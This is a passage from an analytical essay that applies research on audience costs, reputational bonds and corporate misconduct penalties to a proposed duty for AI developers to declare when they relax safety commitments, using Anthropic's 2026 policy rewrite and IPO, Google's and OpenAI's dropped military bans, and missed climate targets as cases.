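Fearon assumed that audiences punish leaders who back down. This is hard to check with real leaders, because nobody can observe how popular a leader would have been without making the threat. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, instead ran experiments within public opinion surveys. People read about a hypothetical president in a foreign crisis, and Tomz varied what the president said and did. The basic comparison is between a president who stays out of the conflict from the start and one who threatens force and then stays out. Events abroad end the same way in both versions, so any extra disapproval of the second president is an audience cost.

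Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they increased with the level of escalation. When respondents explained their disapproval, they tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence. Other researchers have since run this type of experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and found audience costs in all seven countries.

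The penalty for backing down may be too small to change what a leader does. Trager and Vavreck object in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare audience costs with the political costs of going to war. A president who would lose five points of approval by retreating and fifteen by fighting an unpopular war will still retreat. A developer's audience cost has to be compared with the money it could make by breaking its promise, and a survey about presidents cannot measure either.

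The basic comparison also combines two reasons for disapproval. Unlike the president who stays out, the one who makes an empty threat has both broken his word and threatened to use force. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) call these the inconsistency cost and the belligerence cost. Someone who opposes military threats would disapprove of the threat even if the president had carried it out. Researchers need further comparisons to separate the two costs, such as a president who threatens force and then uses it. Kertzer and Brutger conclude that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance depends on who the leader's supporters are, since hawks tend to object to the broken word and doves to the threat. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also questions whether the stories used in earlier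 surveys show that voters are worried about their country's reputation.

The belligerence cost has no obvious counterpart for AI companies. A few investors might resent a company for having promised safeguards at all, but most people would not. So only the inconsistency cost applies, and the original experiments probably overstate it.

A developer usually promises restraint, for example that it will not release the model without the filter. A closer parallel is therefore a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in, which Levy and colleagues (2015) asked people about in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*. Respondents punished this leader too, though less than one who dropped a threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication that other researchers ran in July and August 2021, again found a penalty for empty threats but found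 none for breaking a promise to stay out.

The closest available evidence suggests that the penalty is small or absent. It may be larger for developers, because voters can forgive a broken promise to stay out of a war if the intervention looks worthwhile, but most people would see no benefit from removing a filter. This is a guess about a different audience, though, and a rule should not assume that the public punishes all broken promises alike.

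### The historical critics

If audience costs are important, historians should be able to find leaders who incurred them or acted out of fear of them. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They concentrated on cases that should have favoured the theory, with a clear ultimatum or public talk of national honour. They found no clear case of the most persuasive kind, in which a public opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished the leader for failing to act. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which had the clearest ultimatum by their criteria, the democratic side backed down and the public did not punish its leader.

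Snyder and Borghard offer several explanations. One is that leaders seldom make threats that leave them no way out. The Eisenhower administration, for instance, promised to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which almost any response would satisfy. Snyder and Borghard also cite an older study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Another explanation is that the public cares much more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches the leader's earlier statements. In the few cases where Snyder and Borghard found audience costs, people had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat, and would probably have been angry about a soft one anyway.

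The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012 from about a dozen crises between 1875 and 1962. According to the teaching notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose great-power disputes that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. In the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78, Britain threatened Russia over its gains from the Ottoman Empire. Trachtenberg thinks it hardly mattered whether the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, could have backed down without trouble at home, because Disraeli was willing to fight if the terms were bad. According to Slantchev, Trachtenberg holds that democratic leaders avoid tying their hands, that opponents don't notice when leaders do tie them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

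Slantchev replies that the first two claims are hard to reconcile. If opponents ignore public commitments because they aren't binding, leaders have no reason to avoid making them. He also finds audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute over Morocco, and the government suffered heavy political damage when it accepted a settlement that Germans saw as humiliating.

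A longer draft of Slantchev's reply, *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, adds the 1962 war between China and India. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had negotiated over the border in secret for years, until the opposition made him publish the letters. The outcry was so strong that his government refused all concessions. Snyder and Borghard list the same war as a failure of the theory, because China did not give way. The two readings are compatible, since publicity fixed India's position but did not persuade China to back down. A duty imposed on developers mostly depends on publicity fixing the developer's own position, because the aim is to hold it to its word. That makes the critics' evidence on opponents who stood firm less damaging for this purpose, and their evidence on publics that did not care about consistency more damaging.

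Part of the dispute is whether anyone could observe audience costs even if they were large. A leader who expected heavy punishment for retreating would not retreat, so the punishment would never happen. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, note that some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. Snyder and Borghard think this argument goes too far, because some leaders do fail to carry out their threats and the consequences are then visible. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, are ambivalent about the theory but doubt that case studies are a good way to detect the mechanism.

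Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated audience costs for each country without using democracy as a stand-in. They found that a free press and the rules for appointing and removing leaders affect these costs. By their estimates, larger audience costs would encourage a country to start disputes, since it could commit itself more firmly, but would also discourage its opponents, making the world more peaceful overall.

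Anyone evaluating a duty to declare would face the same difficulty. If no developer ever announced a relaxation, audience costs might be deterring them very effectively, developers might be relaxing safeguards in ways the duty did not cover, or they might not have wanted to relax them at all. An evaluator could not distinguish these possibilities by counting declarations and would need audits or reports from staff.

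### From leaders to developers

Snyder and Borghard point out that the literature mostly concerns specific threats made during a crisis, not commitments made long before, and that it generally treats threats differently from promises. A safety framework is a promise made in advance, so the results do not automatically apply to it. For audience costs to constrain a developer, its audience must know about the promise, notice the retreat, disapprove of it and be able to punish it. For a declaration to influence other developers as well, they must understand that these conditions hold.

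Voters in a crisis can hear a leader's threat in one sentence on the news, but very few of a developer's customers have read its safety framework, let alone kept up with the amendments. The wording is often loose as well, as it was in the Eisenhower administration's threats. Critics could not show that OpenAI had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, as its framework requires, without first agreeing on what is sufficient. Slantchev reports in his draft that free and unbiased media may matter even more for audience costs than a country's form of government. For AI developers, these costs would depend heavily on whether reporters who follow the subject can explain a change of wording to the general public.

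A public declaration helps most by making the retreat visible. Everyone can see that the troops stayed at home when a leader backs down in a crisis, but outsiders can't see that a developer has cut a review team. A duty to declare also simplifies investigations. Experts might need months to settle whether a developer's safeguards fell below what it promised, but once an employee has revealed the change, anyone can check whether the developer announced it. A developer that is willing to hide a relaxation may ignore the duty too, but it would then have broken a second rule, and people may care about the concealment even if they have no opinion about filters.

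If people punish inconsistency, a developer suffers for breaking its word, but if Snyder and Borghard are right, people punish policies they dislike and the promise adds little. A declaration could still be useful in that case, because parents, hospitals or security officials who would object to the missing filter can only do so if they know about it. Slantchev suggests in his draft that audience costs might arise in this way, when the public opposes a retreat because it thinks the retreat is wrong, and that the effect in the model would be the same. But the developer would then lose little by relaxing a safeguard that few people cared about, such as protection against the theft of model weights, even if it had solemnly promised to keep it.

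Angry voters can support the opposition, and a developer's customers can go to a competitor. But if A's claim about B is true, B, one of the nearest substitutes, has even weaker safeguards than A, so a customer who left A for B over safety would make things worse. Staff, investors and directors have other options. Scholars of authoritarian states have argued that a small elite can create audience costs if its members have reasons to punish the leader, can act together, and could do so where foreigners would notice. Senior researchers and large investors are more like such an elite than like an electorate. Some of them would know about a relaxation without any announcement, but a declaration tells them all at once and lets each know that the others know, which makes it easier for them to act together. Evidence on corporate reputation is needed to judge whether companies really lose money or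 staff in this way.

A's fear of its own audience is enough to deter it from making a false excuse. Rivals need to understand A's position only if the declaration is meant to influence them, for example by convincing C and D that A would not have taken such a step lightly. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian governments understood the domestic politics of the democracies that threatened them, since people tend to see an opponent as more united and less constrained than it is. But McManus, in *Statements of Resolve*, found that foreign adversaries considered factors such as a president's popularity and the views of politicians who could block action when deciding how seriously to take presidential statements. Frontier developers should find it easier to understand a rival's position than governments did during the Cold War, because they compete for the same staff and customers.

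A public threat can make it harder for the opponent to give in, contrary to the last of Slantchev's premises, which Fearon assumed. Slantchev cites Fearon's own example from 1755, when public British troop movements made retreat harder for the French as well. If A announces that B has released a dangerous model without protection, B's managers may not want to add the missing filter the following week, because that would look like a confession. A private warning before the declaration might get the filter installed with less resistance. But it would also give B time to prepare a reply, and the public would learn nothing if the two companies then settled the matter privately.

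### When the promise has an exit

The argument so far assumes that a developer breaks a promise when it relaxes its safeguards, but under a competitor-conditional clause it may not. For example, OpenAI can relax its safeguards without breaking its promise when the conditions in its clause hold. The public then learns from a declaration that the company has retreated, but people who punish only inconsistency have no reason to punish it.

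Snyder and Borghard describe how political leaders get the same result by improvising. A leader can say that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, or that circumstances have changed. They mention the Reagan administration, which dropped a threat against Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. They conclude that the theory applies to far fewer cases if leaders can easily escape by claiming changed circumstances, and they cite survey experiments in which audience costs shrank sharply when a president could point to new information. A developer that adopts a competitor-conditional clause also appeals to changed circumstances, but writes the appeal years in advance.

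The figures for developer A can show the effect of an exit. Relaxing is still worth 100 to A. Suppose A would lose 150 if it broke an unconditional promise, but only 20 in grumbling if it used a published exit. Suppose also that A would lose a further 400 if outsiders exposed its claim about B as false.

| A's promise | A's loss if the claim about B is true | A's loss if the claim about B is false | What A does |
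|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 150 | 150 | Keeps its safeguards either way |
| An exit, and nobody can check the claim | 20 | 20 | Relaxes either way |
| An exit, and outsiders expose a false claim | 20 | 420 | Relaxes only if the claim is true |

Without an exit clause, A is held to its promise even when its safeguards no longer protect anyone. With an exit clause that nobody can check, A has in effect made no promise. A declaration alone doesn't fix this, because A can make the same declaration whether or not its claim is true. The audience cost falls on the developers who deserve it only when outsiders can test the claim, because developers then incur it for making a false statement about B rather than for backing away from the promise. A declaration without a justification therefore probably does little to deter developers with exit clauses from using pretexts, although people who might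 be harmed still learn from it that something has changed.

The figure of 20 might be too low. People may remember that a company promised to be careful but forget the conditions, or never have heard of them. They may also feel that an exit does not fully excuse the company. Specialists criticized Anthropic when it dropped its commitment to pause, even though it had the right to amend its policy, but their criticism is a much smaller cost than a loss of 150.

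An exit clause can also contain promises. OpenAI would not break its word by using its clause, but it would if it skipped the steps the clause requires. Specific steps make it easier to catch a developer that has skipped one. "Rigorously confirm" is hard to enforce because outsiders can't say how much testing counts as rigorous. A promise to publish an independent laboratory's test results on the rival's model before relaxing any safeguards would leave much less room for argument, and a journalist could quickly check whether the developer had kept it.

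Developers, like diplomats, have a reason to avoid that sort of wording. A company that thinks it may want to relax its safeguards will prefer a wide exit clause with vague conditions, because it expects to lose less when it uses the clause. Readers can therefore take a hint about the company's intentions from how wide the clause is. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative mechanisms, but a narrow exit clause would do some of both, since it would bind the developer more tightly and suggest that the developer did not expect to need it. The hint is useful only while the text stays the same. A developer could widen its clause in May and rely on it in June without breaking its word either time. To cover the change in May, a duty to declare relaxations would have to treat widening an exit clause as a relaxation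 too.

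## Reputation as a bond, and whether companies lose it

A developer that uses an exit clause has technically kept its word, but its customers may still trust its promises less and buy from someone else. Economists have studied this kind of loss for more than forty years, mainly to explain why companies keep promises that no court would enforce.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, considered a company whose customers cannot judge its goods until they have bought them. The company could make shoddy goods, charge the full price and keep the difference, but only once, because customers would find out and stay away. Honesty is more profitable than cheating only if the company earns enough from returning customers, so the price has to be somewhat higher than the cost of making good products. If competition has removed that profit, the company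 has no future earnings to lose by cheating.

In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) compared safeguards for a bargain to the hostages that rulers once exchanged. A good hostage is precious to the ruler who gives it but worth little to the one who receives it, who might otherwise keep it. An AI developer's reputation is a poor hostage by that test. If customers leave developer A, some will go to its rival B, so B gains by accusing A of lying even if A told the truth.

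A reputational bond is the future income or trust that a company would lose if others caught it breaking its word. It works like a deposit, except that nobody holds the money.

### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose a developer gains G by breaking a promise. Let V be the present value of the profit it will earn from being trusted, and p the chance that outsiders catch it. If it keeps the promise, it has V. If it breaks the promise, it gains G for certain and keeps V only if nobody catches it, so on average it has G + (1 − p)V. Keeping the promise is better if V is larger than that sum, which simplifies to:

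G < p × V

V covers many years of profit. If trust is worth R a year, starting next year, and the interest rate is r, then V = R/(1 + r) + R/(1 + r)² + … = R/r. If R is 20 and r is 5 percent, V is 400, the loss assumed for A in the earlier examples. Relaxing its safeguards is worth 100 to A, so A keeps its word if the chance of exposure is above one in four.

This result depends heavily on how much trust A would lose and how long that trust would otherwise have lasted. If A loses only a tenth of the trust, exposure costs it 40, and it would break its word even if it were certain to be caught. Or suppose A thinks there is a 15 percent chance each year that a competitor will overtake it and make its reputation worthless. A then discounts future profit at about 20 percent a year instead of 5, and V falls from 400 to about 100. A developer that expects the next few years to decide which company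 wins has little reason to protect a reputation that would earn profits over decades.

Anthropic has told investors something similar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi whose criticism of Anthropic's policy appeared above, summarizes the document the company filed before its stock-market listing. According to him, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to do the work of improving AI.

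Audience costs and reputational bonds both penalize a broken promise, but people impose the penalties for different reasons. Voters punish a leader for an empty threat the leader has already made, while customers leave a company because of how they expect it to treat them in the future, and they may not be angry. Fearon's audience cost also rises as a confrontation continues, whereas A could repeat its promise many times without increasing its future profits. Fearon's model has no p because everyone sees the leader retreat.

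If a developer obeys a duty to declare, outsiders are almost certain to learn that it has relaxed a safeguard. The duty does much less to raise the chance that they will find out if the developer's stated reason is false.

### Who holds the bond

Customers can quickly stop paying a developer, but relaxing a safeguard often does them no harm. A hospital that uses a model for its paperwork gets the same service after the developer removes a filter on questions about pathogens. The people in danger are mostly strangers who may never have paid the company.

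Research on corporate misconduct suggests that the damage to a company's reputation depends heavily on whether it harmed people it does business with. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' loss of market value was about equal to their legal penalties, so little of it came from damaged reputation. Investors who have read false accounts must decide whether to trust the company again, while people who live downstream of a factory usually don't buy its products. Removing a filter against biological weapons resembles pollution more than false accounting. Weakening security would be closer to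 false accounting if it also exposed customers' data.

Staff can quit or refuse to work, and a developer would struggle to replace its best researchers. Safety promises help attract some of them. In the discussion that thezvi collected after Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas accepted that the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruiting people concerned about safety, though he thought earlier talk of not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. Staff can also tell outsiders what they know. But many own shares in their employer, so they profit if relaxing safeguards raises the company's value.

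Investors can sell their shares or refuse to provide more money. At Anthropic they would find it hard to do much else, because a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company, according to Mowshowitz. He also reports that before the listing Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. A refusal of new money would therefore have taken a while to hurt the company, although it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

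Some investors may even reward a relaxation, which would turn the loss in the formula into a gain. In February 2026 the news site Coinlive reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. It cited Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, who thinks changes in how companies talk about safety show investors and policymakers that the companies won't let safety hold them back in economic competition.

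Regulators can stop trusting a company to police itself. According to thezvi, many people worried about AI had treated safety frameworks as a compromise in which developers could continue development for now because they had promised to stop if they could not meet their own conditions. If a developer drops the promise, those people have reason to ask for legislation instead. Governments are also large customers and can cancel contracts.

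If company C has held back partly because company A did, C may stop holding back once A relaxes its safeguards. This punishes A by giving it a stronger competitor, but it also makes everyone else less safe. Rivals can also refuse to enter future agreements. In thezvi's view, Anthropic's rewrite made it harder for the companies to coordinate with each other and with governments.

### When the law adds to the loss

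If a developer that breaks its word also faces a legal penalty F with probability q, the condition becomes G < pV + qF. In the United States, F depends mostly on whether the developer has said something false, and dropping a promise openly is usually legal.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If A's website says that every model has a misuse filter, the statement becomes false when A removes the filter from one of them. If A corrects the website at the same time, the Commission has a much weaker case. The Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead it obtains an order, and the company faces large penalties if it violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed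 to pay $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 increased its exposure under securities law, because investors who buy newly listed shares can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law that shields many corporate forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also listed its chief executive's reputation among the risks to the business. The newsletter The State of AI points out that talk of extinction had carried little risk for Anthropic until then, and had even helped set it apart from competitors. In a prospectus, the company can be liable for what it says about the same danger.

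Once a company is listed, investors who sue over a misleading statement usually have to show that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless, and that they lost money because of it. Vague promises rarely support such a claim. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Hewlett-Packard, which had praised its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The court considered the code aspirational, and a safety framework made up of goals would probably be treated similarly. Anthropic describes the targets in the safety roadmap it introduced in 2026 as public goals "rather than being hard commitments". This wording reduces both its legal exposure and what critics can fairly accuse it of.

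A company takes even less legal risk by saying nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main anti-fraud rule, investors cannot sue over an omission unless it made a statement misleading. A listed developer that quietly cut its review team might therefore face no claim unless it had described the reviews to investors. Legally requiring developers to declare when they relax safeguards would close part of this gap.

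California's SB 53 covers safety statements more directly, forbidding frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would probably violate the Act if it announced that relaxing a safeguard would add little risk when its own tests showed the opposite, but probably not if it had made an honest mistake about a rival's filters.

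If developer A lies about developer B's model, B may have a legal claim of its own. American law lets a company sue a competitor that misrepresents that company's products in commercial advertising, though A would argue that a safety notice is not advertising. B has the money and technical records to bring such a case, while few customers have either.

### What happened to companies that missed climate targets

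Climate pledges offer a larger sample than AI does. Like safety frameworks, they are voluntary promises about harm to third parties, and the company reports on its own progress. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*), followed 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets and another 320 stopped reporting on theirs before the outcome could be known, which left almost four in ten without a reported success.

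Jiang, Kim and Lu found no significant share price reaction when companies missed their targets, no significant change in the tone of press coverage or in environmental ratings, and no significant rise in shareholder proposals on the environment. Yet companies' press coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets.

This result doesn't prove that nobody cared. With only 88 failures, ordinary market movements could easily hide a drop in share prices of a few tenths of a percent. A company can also miss an emissions target through bad luck, whereas a developer chooses to relax a safeguard. Most importantly, the study found that few people knew the outcomes. Companies had announced their targets prominently but reported the failures, if at all, in places that mostly specialists read.

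The 320 vanished targets are the best argument for a duty to declare, since such a duty would have forced those companies to say they were giving up. The 88 missed targets show how little a declaration may achieve if the company can put it deep in a long report. A prominent notice in a standard place might have produced a reaction if low awareness was the problem, but it would not have if investors did not think missed targets would affect profits. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and the right design for a declaration depends on which is correct.

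### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's version 3.0 of its policy is the most public retreat from a safety promise by any frontier developer. It removed the 2023 commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever Anthropic could build models faster than it could meet its own safety procedures. It made smaller cuts too. Williams and Freund note that the old policy set out safeguards for two capability levels ahead, while the new one covers only the next. Anthropic also stopped promising to write an "affirmative case" for models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

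Anthropic announced all this in a blog post. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that he did not think the company was "making any kind of U-turn". Most of the press disagreed. For example, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal headline that Anthropic was dialling back its safety commitments.

The public had no warning of the new policy, although Drake Thomas says that employees could read early discussion of something like it in January 2025, and that many could see near-final drafts for at least three months before its release. Anthropic could therefore have published a draft in November 2025 and waited ninety days without delaying the policy. According to thezvi, the board approved the changes only shortly before the announcement, so Anthropic would have had to label an early draft as a proposal.

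Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. It said that tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that it was high. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It added that some of the old policy's safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place, and cited RAND's statement that the strictest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

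Kaplan cited competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. An outsider could check the RAND quotation and form a view about the state of politics. But Anthropic did not identify a rival model that had made Anthropic's restraint pointless, so nobody could test the competitive argument the way a laboratory could test A's claim about B.

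### The case against Anthropic, and the defence

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, called it unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but held that people who break promises should still be held accountable. He objected to how firmly Anthropic's staff had presented the policy. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company, and some had told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

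An exchange involving Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, became the main evidence in the dispute. Hubinger had once rebuked a critic for saying that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, and wrote that the conditions were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he maintained that he had described the conditions and had never said that they could not change. Habryka replied in effect that conditions the company can change whenever it likes are not a commitment.

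Ruben Bloom, another critic, objected that Anthropic had retreated before. Employees had told him in 2022 not to worry because the company would not push the frontier of AI. After that assurance lapsed, the safety policy replaced it, and now Anthropic had retreated from the policy too. Under the bond model, a second retreat should damage a company's reputation more than the first, because people who attributed the first to circumstances may start to see a habit.

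Anthropic's staff defended the company in different ways. Sam Bowman wrote that it had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments to report on risks still carried some weight. Thomas thought version 3.0 was a substantial improvement, but said the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He counted himself among those who had acted poorly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that a company cannot foresee enough to bind itself wisely years in advance.

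Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They were less worried than others about the lost pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The episode is therefore limited evidence about reputational bonds, since Anthropic could lose little trust among people who had not believed the promise. Those who felt betrayed were the people who had believed it most firmly.

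### What the rewrite cost

It is hard to find a financial loss from the rewrite. Shortly before it, investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion, according to Coinlive. On May 28, three months after the rewrite, the company announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. That growth was slow by Anthropic's standards, but Mowshowitz blames unpopular models, a dispute over data retention and a strong competing model from OpenAI, and does not mention the safety policy.

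These figures can't show what would have happened without the rewrite. Anthropic was growing so fast that losing a few percent of its customers wouldn't have been noticeable, and some investors may have welcomed the end of the pause commitment. In the same week, Anthropic was also refusing to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Even thezvi gave the company credit for that, and far more people heard about it than about version 3.0. Anthropic's public reputation for principle may well have improved that week, even as specialists accused it of breaking its word.

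There is little evidence about how the rewrite affected staff. A researcher who left Anthropic that month wrote in a farewell letter that "the world is in peril", but he had resigned before the rewrite and did not immediately respond to a request for comment on it, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Another researcher, Coxon, joined in 2026 because of Anthropic's safety reputation and later resigned. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Neither departure was clearly caused by the rewrite, and nobody outside the company knows how many candidates turned down a job because of it.

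Critics returned to the subject nine months later. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised a public declaration against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The accompanying press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), presents the declaration as a challenge to the company's branding before the listing. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the organisers cite the February rewrite and the loss of the pause commitment, and also complain about lobbying and the race to build self-improving AI. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon,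 who wants AI built as fast as possible.

"Quietly" doesn't fit a change that Anthropic announced in a blog post and discussed with TIME. The organisers could cite the change easily because Anthropic had published it along with its reasons. The most realistic effect of a declaration may be to give critics a dated fact that they can use later, when the company is vulnerable.

The shares nevertheless closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17 percent above the offer price, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The first-day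 gain is weak evidence that investors ignored the statement, because banks usually price new shares low enough to rise on the first day. The amount raised is stronger evidence, because any fear the statement caused did not prevent a record sale.

Anthropic announced its latest release delay eleven days after the listing, although no pause commitment required it (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April, thezvi had written that he would publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at real cost. This delay, at six weeks, may not count as extended. It shows that the company could still restrain itself without the old promise, but not whether fear for its reputation contributed to the decision.

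One of thezvi's readers complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety in the first place. If audiences do behave this way, a developer can avoid the penalty by promising very little. A duty to declare relaxations could make this worse, because it applies only to companies that have promised something.

### Changes that few people noticed

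Anthropic's amendment of May 14, 2025 shows how little attention a smaller change can attract. It removed more kinds of insider from the threats that Anthropic's security standard has to cover. Anthropic's updates page called it "a minor revision" and described it in two sentences. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed it out on LessWrong after the release of Claude Opus 4, and some specialists complained. It never became a story in the general press, and the November 2026 charges that Constantin lists do not include it.

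Yet this amendment went further than version 3.0 in one respect. It lowered a requirement that was about to apply to a model people could use, while version 3.0 left existing protections in place and weakened promises about the future. The reaction seems to have depended on how easy the change was to explain, and "Anthropic drops its promise to pause" makes a better headline than a footnote about which insiders count as sophisticated. Since Anthropic published both changes, the p in the bond condition has to reflect not only whether a change is published but also whether somebody reads it, understands it and tells others.

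In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Under this pressure, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed that list on February 4, 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They did not draw attention to the removal, which journalists found by comparing the old and new pages.

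Human rights groups objected and some employees complained on internal message boards, but nothing on the scale of the 2018 protests followed. One reason may be that staff had become less able to punish Google, which had dismissed about 50 people in April 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The share price fell by more than 7 percent the next day, but this doesn't show how investors reacted to the announcement. Google's parent company had published its quarterly results on the afternoon of the announcement, and analysts blamed the fall on disappointing cloud revenue and a plan to spend $75 billion.

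The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. "Boy oh boy has that changed", Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). When every large developer drops the same promise, customers who object have no better alternative, and no company's reputation suffers much relative to the others.

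### The users who left OpenAI

Customers did leave in one case. At the end of February 2026, hours after the US government acted against Anthropic for refusing its terms, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models to the military for classified work. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on February 28 at almost four times the previous day's rate. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording against domestic surveillance.

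The number of people who left for good was probably small. Organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part, but that figure included people who had only signed up on a website or shared a message. Even if all of them had left, they would have been about one in 600 of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI then counted. A daily rate of removals can also quadruple from a low base and fall back within a week. Altman's quick concession suggests that OpenAI took the reaction seriously anyway, perhaps because it worried about its staff, some of whom had publicly sided with Anthropic.

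OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. The Intercept reported the deletion, but no comparable wave of customers left. Two years later people reacted to a contract, which was easier to picture than a change of wording. They also had an obvious alternative, because Anthropic had just refused similar work even though refusing did it some harm, and switching took about a minute.

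A hospital or bank that has built its systems around A's model can't easily leave. Its staff would have to test another model and perhaps rewrite software, so it would want a strong reason to switch. It would also need an alternative safer than B. C and D still have their safeguards and could win the customers that A loses, so both have a commercial reason to keep them for a while. That reason disappears for each of them if it expects the other to relax first.

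## Justification and the problem of false excuses

C and D will decide whether to follow A partly based on the reason A gives. If B really has released a dangerous model without protection, C and D face the same change in circumstances as A. If A made the story up, nothing has changed except A's own safeguards. Requiring developers to publish their reasons should help outsiders tell which has happened, but it can also help a dishonest developer, because people tend to forgive a company that offers a plausible reason.

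A developer's invocation of a competitor-conditional clause is pretextual if the clause's condition does not hold, or if it holds but the developer would have relaxed its safeguards anyway. To apply this definition, an investigator has to find out what the competitor did and what the developer would have done if the competitor had behaved well. Tests on the competitor's model can show what the competitor did. The evidence about the developer is mostly in its own emails and minutes.

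### Three cases

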